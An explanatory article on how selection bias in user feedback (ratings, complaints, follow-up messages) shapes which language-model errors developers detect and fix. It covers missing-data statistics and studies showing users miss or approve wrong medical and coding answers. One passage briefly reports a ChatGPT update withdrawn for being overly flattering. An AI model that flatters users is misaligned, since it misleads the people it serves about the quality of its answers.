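# How selection bias in deployment feedback shapes which AI errors get corrected

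## How a model's error reaches its developer

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the cases in a dataset and the cases it should represent. It affects which AI errors get fixed because companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about many of their models' mistakes from users. Users rate answers, write complaints, rephrase their questions or give up, and developers use records of this behaviour to decide what to fix. But a mistake appears in these records only if a user encounters it, recognises it and reacts. The mistakes a developer knows about may therefore be quite unlike those its model makes.

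Deployment feedback is everything a developer learns about a model's answers from their use after release. Some of it is explicit judgement that users choose to give, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating or a complaint. The rest is implicit, and the developer infers a judgement from what users do, such as copying an answer, rephrasing a question or leaving.

### Errors and unhappy users

An error here is an answer that a competent reviewer with enough time would judge wrong or harmful, whether or not the user was satisfied. Users sometimes dislike correct answers and approve of wrong ones. Suppose someone asks whether a home office qualifies for a tax deduction. The model correctly answers that it does not, and the user, who had hoped for the money, clicks thumbs-down. Another user asks for the average yearly return on an investment that rose 50% in one year and fell 50% in the next. The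 model averages the two figures and answers zero. The user clicks thumbs-up because zero looks reasonable, although the investment has lost a quarter of its value.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant inside Google, calls this gap between perception and correctness "a fundamental challenge for any feedback-based evaluation". In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a report on a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public, paid crowdworkers reviewed answers that users had rated and disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes. This suggests that a developer who treats every rating as a correctness label will mislabel many answers. The figures do not measure how often users mistake a wrong answer for a right one, because crowdworkers have limited time and expertise, and users often like a casual reply for its charm.

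### The channels

The most visible channel is the rating button. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's version as of May 2023. Users could click a thumb up or down beside each answer, then explain their rating in a text window with checkboxes. Anyone who asked for a second answer could also rate it as better, worse or the same as the first. That rating compares the two answers but doesn't show whether either is correct.

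Complaints reach developers through more scattered channels. OpenAI describes an internal tool that it first built to read millions of support tickets. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a software vendor's second-hand summary of a talk about OpenAI's system, also lists sales calls, user interviews and social media, and notes that each channel is biased towards different users and kinds of problem.

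Many users never click a feedback button but do react to an answer in their next message. A message such as "no, that function doesn't exist" is a judgement on the previous answer, and software can search for such messages. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports this kind of feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Conversations that end after a single answer cannot contain any. At Google, Nam and colleagues had a language model score the mood of each follow-up message and found about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's label matched theirs in 75% of cases. Praise is also rare in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), at 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often just end the conversation.

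Logs of user behaviour are even more plentiful but harder to interpret. Developers can see how long a conversation ran and whether the user came back the next week, but a user who stays away gives no reason. Developers can make these signals more useful with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to two versions of a model and check which version gets more thumbs-up, more return visits or fewer complaints. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but within each group, the users who click a rating may still differ from those who don't.

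Users rate few of the answers they get. The clearest figure for a recent working tool comes from Google, where Nam and colleagues sampled 372 regular users of the coding assistant and went through nine weeks of logs from spring 2025. Of roughly 36,000 turns, about 200 (0.6%) got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these fell in 2% of conversations. On Meta's consumer chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, put the share of messages with a "Love" reaction (a heart that the user adds with a long press) at about 0.1%, though that counts one kind of praise and no criticism. Ratings were more common on Meta's earlier research chatbot. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports 2.6% thumbs-up and 2.2% thumbs-down, with 31% of users giving at least one.

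These figures are all companies' counts for their own products, and there seems to be no independent figure for ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. The public evidence supports only a rough range, from a few ratings per thousand answers to a few per hundred. The rate also depends heavily on whether users are asked for feedback. In the trial reported in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), the procedure included asking participants for feedback on each completed analysis, and they sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations.

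Researchers with access to the logs tend to treat rated conversations as a separate population. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, sampled about 100,000 conversations evenly from US traffic and another 100,000 from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It based most of its analysis on the first sample, citing "the potential for strong selection bias" in the second. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses rated Claude conversations to follow trends over time, warns against comparing its absolute rates with those in general traffic, because users may mostly rate answers that were notably good or bad.

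### What developers do with feedback

Developers use user feedback to build tests as well as to find faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes one such test. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer. It then measures whether the answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are especially error-prone and that the rates do not represent ordinary use. Because the test includes only conversations in which a user caught an error, a model could improve a great deal on it and still make as many unflagged errors as before. Outsiders have little information for judging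 how much that matters. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

Developers also use feedback in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated answers more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that cut GPT-4's rate of fabrication. Han and colleagues trained a reward model at Meta on a million examples to predict the Love reaction. It was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes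 gave appropriate refusals low scores. A signal can therefore predict user behaviour well but carry little information about whether an answer is true.

The last main use of feedback is in deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update, describes a small A/B test before launch that compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Meta can run a similar check without live users. Across ten versions of its chatbot, the Love reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions that followed. Han and colleagues recommend using this score to block bad releases, but only alongside separate checks for factuality, helpfulness and safety.

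Privacy settings limit which conversations reach the developer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and that by default it does not train on data from business products. Some professional use is therefore left out of the training data before anyone has noticed or reported an error. According to OpenAI's help page of the same name, users who have opted out can still rate an answer, but the entire conversation is then submitted with the rating and can be used for training.

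Developers have other ways to find errors, and for some kinds of error these matter more than user feedback. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers or written marking criteria. OpenAI tests Astra's medical answers on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' use cases, which lets it find bad answers without a complaint from a patient or doctor. Developers also pay annotators to compare answers, and Meta's reward models for helpfulness and safety are based on such comparisons. They hire red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, and ask their own experts to try it out before launch. Unlike user feedback, these methods cover only what somebody thought to test.

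### From error to correction

When correction does begin with a user, it takes seven steps:

1. A user asks a question.
2. The model gives a wrong answer.
3. The user notices that it is wrong.
4. The user reports it, or reacts in some way that the developer can see.
5. The developer picks out this report for attention.
6. The developer makes a fix.
7. The developer checks that the fix worked.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, that went through the whole sequence in spring 2026. On March 26 the company shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported that the assistant repeated itself and forgot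 things. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users had been complaining about quality since early March, in some cases about an unrelated change, and at first Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It needed more than a week to find the cause of this bug, and fixed it on April 10. The company credits users who sent reports through the product's feedback command, or posted reproducible examples, with making the fixes possible.

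This case shows that user feedback can work well, but the fault was also easy to notice. A programmer needs no special knowledge to see that something is wrong when an assistant forgets what it did five minutes ago.

The later steps can go wrong even when the earlier ones go well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how complaints about an overfamiliar tone led the company to search ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after one model launch. Staff traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and removed that signal. By then the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, and its mentions of goblins went up again. OpenAI could see this because it kept counting the word in live traffic. This kind of check is much harder for errors that can't be found by searching for a single odd word, such as a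 subtly wrong legal argument.

### Counting the reports

The second, third and fourth steps can be put into a formula. The noticing probability is the chance that a user recognises an error as one. The reporting probability is the chance that an error, once noticed, leads to feedback the developer can see. Then, for any group of questions:

**expected reports = errors × noticing probability × reporting probability**

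Multiplying the two probabilities gives the propensity, the overall chance that a given error appears in the data. Published rating rates are not enough to calculate it, because they combine ratings of right and wrong answers and contain no information about the errors that users overlooked.

In an invented example of what happens when propensities differ, a model receives 1,000,000 questions. Most are everyday questions, but 50,000 are expert queries, meaning questions whose answers only a specialist can check, whoever asks them. The example leaves out false complaints to keep the arithmetic simple, although real feedback contains many.

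| Invented figures | Everyday questions | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Errors | 47,500 | 10,000 |
| Noticing probability | 60% | 20% |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 1% |
| Propensity | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Expected reports | 570 | 20 |
| Reports per 10,000 questions | 6 | 4 |

Expert queries produce 17% of the errors but only 3% of the reports. The model is wrong four times as often on expert queries, yet they draw fewer reports per question. A developer who ranked topics by complaint rate would therefore conclude that the expert answers were better.

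Collecting more feedback of the same kind would not help. If every user became ten times as likely to report a noticed error, the developer would receive 5,900 reports instead of 590, but expert errors would still make up 3% of them. The developer also cannot infer the expert error rate from the number of reports. Twenty reports of expert errors would also be expected if the model got only 4% of expert queries wrong and users noticed all 2,000 errors, with the reporting probability still at 1%. Expert answers need urgent work in the first case and rather little in the second, but the developer cannot tell from the reports alone which case it faces.

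## When missing ratings mislead: the theory of missing data

Statisticians encountered the developer's problem earlier in surveys, where some people do not reply and may differ from those who do. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Whether missing ratings mislead a developer depends on the same conditions.

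Y is the quality of an answer, 1 if good and 0 if bad. R is 1 if the user rates the answer and 0 otherwise. X is whatever the developer records about every answer, rated or not, such as its topic, language and length. We assume for now that users never misjudge an answer, so every thumbs-up goes to a good answer and every thumbs-down to a bad one. The only remaining difficulty is that most answers get no rating.

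### Three ways for ratings to go missing

Little and Rubin (2019), in *Statistical Analysis with Missing Data*, the standard textbook, distinguish three kinds of missing data. Ratings are *missing completely at random* when every answer has the same chance of getting one, whatever its topic or quality:

**P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)**

This would hold if a chatbot picked one answer in a hundred at random and every user asked for a rating gave one. The rated answers would then be a random sample, and their average rating would differ from the true average only by chance.

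*Missing at random* is a confusing name for a weaker condition. The chance of a rating may vary with the things the developer records, but among answers with the same records it does not vary with quality:

**P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)**

Suppose half of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are about code and half are about cooking. Users rate 3% of the coding answers and 1% of the cooking answers, and within each subject they are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. If 60% of the coding answers and 90% of the cooking answers are good, the true average is 75%. The developer receives 150 ratings for code and 50 for cooking. Of these 200 ratings, 135 are thumbs-up, so the raw average is 67.5%. But the developer knows the topic of every answer, so they can average each subject separately and weight the two averages equally, which gives 75%.

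Ratings are *missing not at random* when the chance of a rating depends on quality even among answers with the same records:

**P(R = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 1 | X)**

For example, a programmer pastes the model's code into a project. If the code runs, the programmer carries on working, but if it crashes, they come back and click thumbs-down. Bad coding answers then get more ratings than good ones. Sorting the answers by topic or length does not correct for this, because whether an answer gets rated depends on whether the code worked, and the developer doesn't know that for the unrated answers.

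The category also depends on what the developer records. If the chatbot ran the code and logged every crash, and only crashes made users more likely to click, the same ratings would be missing at random. The developer could then compare rated and unrated code that crashed. In practice, no log records everything that affects whether a user clicks.

Specialists have sometimes used these terms differently. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's original paper never mentions "missing completely at random" and instead pairs "missing at random" with "observed at random". They also found two definitions of "missing at random" in use. One concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, and the other covers every pattern that could have occurred. Two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, disagreed in print over whether a dataset with no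 gaps was missing at random because they were using different definitions. The broader definition is more useful for user feedback, since the process that leaves some answers unrated will also apply to future answers.

### Answers that nobody can rate

Even when ratings are missing at random, a developer may have none at all for some kinds of answer. *Positivity* is the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being observed:

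**P(R = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every kind of answer x that occurs**

Positivity concerns whether the chance of a rating is zero, whereas the three categories above concern what that chance depends on. Suppose a hospital uses the model through its own software, which has no feedback button. Good and bad answers there both have zero chance of a rating, so they satisfy the equation for missing at random, but the developer learns nothing about them. Conversely, if users rate 0.5% of good answers and 3% of bad ones on every topic, positivity holds but the ratings are missing not at random. Of the three categories, only missing completely at random guarantees positivity, provided there are any ratings at all.

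Without positivity, a developer must rely on assumptions or report a range. Inverse propensity weighting, which weights each observed case by one divided by its propensity, would require dividing by zero. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) addresses the same gap in a related problem, judging a new decision rule from data collected under an old one. One solution there is to give the unobservable cases the lowest possible value, then the highest, and report the resulting range. If the hospital accounts for 20% of all answers, and the developer knows that 90% of the rest are good, then between 72% and 92% of all answers are good.

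A stricter version of the positivity condition matters more for errors. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) require a positive chance of a rating at every level of quality. Suppose users rate plenty of answers about medicines, but no user could recognise one kind of wrong dose. Positivity then holds for the topic as a whole, but the developer could wait years without receiving a complaint about that error.

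### How far off the average rating is

When good and bad answers have different chances of a rating, a short formula gives the resulting error in the average. The product YR equals Y for a rated answer and 0 for an unrated one. The average quality of the rated answers is therefore

E[Y | R = 1] = E[YR] / P(R = 1)

where E means the average over all answers. Subtracting the true average, E[Y], from both sides gives

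E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = (E[YR] − E[Y] × P(R = 1)) / P(R = 1)

Since R is always 0 or 1, P(R = 1) is the same as E[R]. That makes the top line E[YR] − E[Y]E[R], which is the definition of the covariance of Y and R. So

**E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1)**

The covariance between an answer's quality and whether it gets rated is positive if good answers are rated more often than bad ones, negative if bad answers are rated more often, and zero if the two are unrelated.

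Suppose 80% of 10,000 answers are good, and users rate 0.5% of the good answers and 3% of the bad ones. This produces 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. The covariance between an answer being good and being rated is 0.004 − 0.8 × 0.01, or −0.004. Dividing this by the overall rating rate of 0.01 gives a bias of −0.4. Only 40% of the ratings are positive, which is 40 percentage points below the true share of good answers.

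As with the expert queries earlier, more feedback of the same kind would not reduce the bias, because the covariance and the rating rate would grow in proportion. When answers are either good or bad, the bias depends on the true share of good answers and on how many times more likely users are to rate a good answer than a bad one.

### Why more ratings do not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote this formula to separate the quality of a dataset from its size:

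**error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

Here f is the share of all cases that are in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the thing measured, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a case's value and whether it is in the data. The number of ratings enters the formula only through f. If a chatbot doubles its users and people behave as before, it gets twice as many ratings and twice as many unrated answers, so the error stays the same.

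Random sampling avoids this problem because it makes ρ shrink as the population grows. In a simple random sample from N cases, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1). When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink in this way. Meng estimated from a survey of the 2016 US presidential election that ρ was about −0.005 for reported plans to vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation this small, replies from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual formula would give the 2.3 million replies a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the appropriate margin would be about 5 points.

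A chatbot with fairly mild selection has the same problem. Suppose again that 80% of answers are good, and that users rate 0.9% of the good answers and 1.4% of the bad ones. The share of thumbs-up will settle at 72%. With a million ratings, a developer who applied the usual formula for the margin of error would report 72%, give or take 0.1 points, and be wrong by 8 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A random sample of 25 answers, correctly judged, would also have a typical error of 8 points.

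Size does help when the data cover nearly everyone. Meng compares administrative records covering 80% of the population with a survey of 1% of the population that has a 60% response rate, and favours the records if selection is about equally strong in both. Chatbot ratings have far lower coverage. The Google programmers described earlier, for example, rated 0.6% of turns.

A developer who knew ρ could subtract the error. But everyone in the sample has R = 1, so, as Meng notes, the sample contains no direct information about how its members differ from people outside it.

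### One set of ratings, two possible chatbots

In the earlier example, the 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down on 10,000 answers came from a model that was right 80% of the time, but a much worse model could have received the same ratings.

| | Worse model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Bad answers | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of good answers rated | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of bad answers rated | 1% | 3% |
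| Thumbs-up | 40 | 40 |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 60 |

A developer who sees only the two counts cannot tell which of the two models it has, and other models could produce the same counts. Chen and colleagues show that the number of good answers equals the number of thumbs-up divided by the chance that a good answer gets rated, and likewise for bad answers and thumbs-down. The developer knows the counts but not the chances, which can take any values that make the good and bad answers add up to the total. Almost any share of good answers is therefore consistent with some pair of chances.

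The ratings do set outer limits, however. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gets such limits by splitting a population into its observed and missing parts. For ratings,

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0)

The developer knows that users rated 1% of all answers and that 40% of those rated answers are good. The share of good answers among the other 99% could be anything from 0% to 100%. The share among all answers could therefore be anywhere from 0.4%, if every unrated answer is bad, to 99.4%, if every unrated answer is good. This range is 99 percentage points wide, which equals the share of answers without a rating.

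Manski calls this uncertainty an identification problem and distinguishes it from the imprecision of a small sample. A hundred times as many answers with the same rating rate would give the same range. Ordinary margins of error cover only the imprecision. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) recommend that polls use a total margin that also allows for the worst case among people who do not respond. For the 100 ratings, the total margin is 49.5 points, compared with roughly 10 for the usual margin.

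People have objected to ranges this wide before. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954, but by 1977, according to Manski, Cochran had come to think the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The complaint is partly fair, since no developer will plan around the possibility that 0.4% of its answers are good. But the developer can reject that figure only by using evidence from outside the ratings, such as benchmark results or its own experience with the model.

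### Assumptions that narrow the range

The strongest assumption is that ratings are missing at random, meaning that the chance of a rating does not depend on quality. Under this assumption, the 0.4% to 99.4% range narrows to a single figure, 40%. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible for data that people produce in everyday life, and proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

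A more modest approach is to assume a limit on how much the chances of rating good and bad answers differ. If users are k times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, the true odds that an answer is good are k times the odds among the ratings. In the example, the rated odds are 40 to 60. A developer willing to assume that k lies between 1 and 3 can conclude that between 40% and 67% of answers are good. The true share for the better model in the table is outside this range because its users are six times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. The reliability of the range therefore depends on how well the developer can justify the upper limit of 3.

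Some of the missing data may be missing for a harmless reason. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) treats some missing HIV results in a Malawi study this way because careless data collection caused the gaps. The chatbot equivalent would be a technical fault that hid the rating button on a random 30% of answers. The developer could set those answers aside and work with the other 7,000. That narrows the range only slightly, to between 0.6% and 99.1%, because most of the missing ratings still come from users who chose not to click.

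Changing the rating rate can reveal more about how many answers are good. Suppose a developer randomly assigns some users to see a pop-up, and they rate half of the answers they receive. If 35% of that group's answers get a thumbs-up and 15% get a thumbs-down, between 35% and 85% must be good. Random assignment makes the two groups' answers equally good on average, so the same range applies to users without the pop-up, provided the pop-up does not change what people ask or how they judge answers. Manski combines groups in the same way, keeping only the values that fall within every group's range. For example, if the possible survival rates for three doctors' patients are 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, and the true rates are assumed to be equal, the shared rate must be between 50% and 60%.

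Chen and colleagues use a language model to score every conversation, including those the user did not rate. Their key assumption is that, among conversations with the same true quality and the same records, the score is unrelated to whether the user left a rating. Suppose the model gives a high score to 90% of the answers with a thumbs-up and 20% of those with a thumbs-down. Under this assumption, the same percentages apply to unrated good and bad answers. The worse chatbot in the table would then have high scores on 48% of its unrated answers, and the better one on 76%. The developer can check which figure is closer to the actual share of high scores among the unrated answers.

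To test the method, Chen and colleagues took 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com that annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models played customers and estimated the chance that each would leave a rating. The scores narrowed the range for average satisfaction by about 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The most promising scores came from prompts that asked a neutral auditor whether the customer's problem had been solved.

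The test used simulated customers, and the assumption can't be tested on real data. There is also reason to doubt it for errors, because the bad answers that users rate are likely to be the obvious ones, and a model that catches obvious mistakes may miss subtle ones. If the model gave high scores to 70% of the unrated bad answers from the worse chatbot, the developer would conclude that about 82% of all answers were good, when only 40% were.

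### The LaunchCast study

Researchers can measure selection directly if they also collect ratings that users did not choose to give. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues did this with LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first published in 2007). Listeners could rate each song from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played them next.

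For three weeks in August and September 2006, US listeners could join the study by clicking a link in the player, and 35,786 people contributed data. Most of the analysis covers the 5,400 participants who already had at least ten ratings on file. Each participant answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs, each with a 30-second clip, that the researchers had picked at random from a set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with the ones the same people had earlier chosen to give songs in the set.

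Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the randomly chosen songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate. Being in a study apparently did not change how people rated, because in about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song both in the study and by choice, and the two ratings agreed well.

In the questionnaire, 64.85% of participants said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. They also estimated how often they rate songs they hear, depending on how much they like them.

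| Opinion of the song | Rate it "very often" | Never rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 4.7% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 2.3% |
| Like | 72.6% | 0.1% |
| Love | 93.9% | 0.1% |

People are more likely to rate something when they strongly like or dislike it. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) saw a similar pattern in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, which reanalysed Yahoo! Music data on 2,361 users. One star was the most common rating for songs that users chose themselves, followed by five stars, while for randomly assigned songs, each higher star rating was less common than the one below it.

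Marlin and colleagues used the random ratings to estimate the chance that a song had a rating on file, given what the listener would think of it. The chance was 1.4% for a song the listener would give one star and 22.5% for a song they would give five. Much of this selection probably happened before anyone decided whether to rate a song, because the estimates include songs the listener never heard, and the service tended to play people what they liked. This may explain why disliked songs were less likely to have ratings, even though most people said in the questionnaire that they very often rate songs they hate.

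The researchers then tried to predict the random ratings from about 218,000 self-chosen ones. A model that treated the missing ratings as missing at random was off by 1.21 stars on average. When they gave the model the chances of an item being rated, estimated from the random ratings of 400 other participants, the error fell to 0.71. A model that had to learn these chances did much worse, even when it started from those estimates. It tended to settle on the implausible solution that almost every missing rating was a two. The small random sample therefore supplied information that the much larger set of self-chosen ratings lacked.

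Marlin and colleagues caution that different distributions do not by themselves prove that ratings are missing not at random. The chance of a rating might depend only on other information in the data, such as a listener's earlier ratings, which a comparison of averages leaves out. They base their case on both the distributions and what participants said about their own behaviour, and call the combined evidence "compelling". The people who clicked the link were also volunteers, so the study has a random sample of songs but not of listeners.

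For chatbots, the study supports the claims that people's opinions affect whether they rate and that a modest number of randomly chosen cases can expose the resulting bias. The comparison doesn't extend to whether ratings are accurate. A song's rating records the listener's own taste, which the listener can't be mistaken about, but a chatbot user can give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer and never find out. Meng's formula also applies only when the recorded values can be trusted.

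If every user rated every answer, the developer would know exactly how many answers users liked, but not how many were right. The range of 0.4% to 99.4% depends on the assumption that users judge correctly. Without that assumption, all 40 thumbs-up could be on bad answers and all 60 thumbs-down on good ones, so the share of good answers could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

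## Errors that users miss or reward

A user who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong may do nothing, which leaves the developer without a judgement of that answer. The user may also approve it, by clicking thumbs-up or copying it into a report, which gives the developer a mistaken judgement. Both problems can arise when users are unlikely to notice an error, but getting more people to rate answers fixes only the missing judgements.

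### Absent and mistaken judgements

Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers about pension rules. Users notice 20% of the errors, and 1% of users rate their answer, whether or not they noticed the error. The developer receives two thumbs-down and eight thumbs-up. If every user rated their answer, the developer would receive 200 thumbs-down and 800 thumbs-up, so 80% of the ratings would still be positive even though every answer is wrong.

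A short formula gives the effect on a mixture of good and bad answers. Let q be the share of answers that are good, a the chance that a user approves a good answer, and b the chance that a user approves a bad one. If everyone rates,

**share of thumbs-up = q × a + (1 − q) × b**

and therefore

**q = (share of thumbs-up − b) / (a − b)**

If everyone who notices an error clicks thumbs-down and everyone else clicks thumbs-up, then b, the share of bad answers that users approve, is one minus the probability of noticing the error. Suppose 88% of ratings are thumbs-up and users approve 95% of good answers. Then 80% of all answers are good if users approve 60% of bad ones, but only 53% are good if they approve 80% of bad ones. The developer cannot determine b from the ratings alone, because it depends on which approved answers were wrong, so someone competent has to check a sample of the approved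 answers.

Asking several users about the same answer helps only if most users would notice the error. If each user independently has a 40% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of five will approve it 32% of the time. If each has a 65% chance, a majority will approve it 76% of the time, so five users do worse than one.

### Medical answers and lay readers

Few patients can check the medical advice they get. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered on a telemedicine site. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers classed 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

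| Readers' judgement | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly above the doctors' on all four measures, though these differences could be due to chance. In the formula, a is 95% and b is 87%. If users behaved like these readers, approval would range over only eight percentage points, from 87% for a model that gave only low-accuracy answers to 95% for one that gave only high-accuracy answers.

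However, "low accuracy" is a loose category here. It includes answers that most of the physicians marked only as "maybe" accurate, and those physicians knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians judged AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been acceptable, so readers who approved them may not always have been mistaken. The readers were also only imagining themselves as patients.

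*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study, found much the same gap between lay and expert judgement. Five physicians and ten lay people rated how several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, answered patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated all of them favourably, with little difference between them. The lay people did tend to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians thought them more accurate. The study had too few raters to show how large the gap is in general.

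Both studies asked people for ratings, but Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, looked at feedback that users chose to leave on medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where outsiders publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They gave 1,500 of these chatbots a clinical scenario from a medical benchmark, five times each, and scored the answers automatically. Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, user reviews had almost no correlation with the scores for accuracy and consistency (coefficients ranged from −0.04 to 0.07).

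Of the 6,233 medical chatbots the researchers found, only 573 had star ratings, and 536 of those averaged four stars or more, so the ratings varied little. Yet a model grader, a language model that judges another model's answers, gave at least a quarter of the tested chatbots less than 0.8 out of 1 for factual accuracy. This is weak evidence about any particular chatbot, because its users asked different questions from those in the test and the grader can be wrong, but it gives patients no reason to treat high ratings as a sign of accuracy.

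### Specialists

If a model tells a cardiologist that the human heart has three chambers, the cardiologist will almost certainly notice the error, and whether the developer hears about it depends only on whether the cardiologist reports it. But specialists also ask about cases they are less sure of, where a convincing answer can change their minds.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer and cited sources from an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout, a freely downloadable Meta model. They judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

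In 48 cases, however, the physician began with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

In another 44 cases, the physician and the assistant were both wrong at first, and none of these physicians reached the right answer. The assistant was therefore wrong in 92 cases, and the physician finished with the right answer in a third of them. The probability of noticing an error may have been somewhat higher than a third, because a physician can reject the assistant's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

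The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the errors with convincing sources may have been harder to spot anyway. But these physicians had to settle on their own answer before they saw the assistant's. Most users lack that advantage, and people often consult a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

### Code that fails when run

Errors in code are often easier to notice than errors in medical advice, because a crash shows even a beginner that something is wrong. But running a program reveals only the faults that the run triggers. A payroll script that mishandles leap years can pass every check its user makes in 2027 and fail the following February.

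In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) asked 12 programmers, nearly all of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5, the model used in the free version at the time. Participants had 20 minutes and could search the web and documentation and run the code. All of them tested code from at least one answer, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers 39.34% of the time.

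Seven of the 12 said logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had made wrong answers believable. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it.

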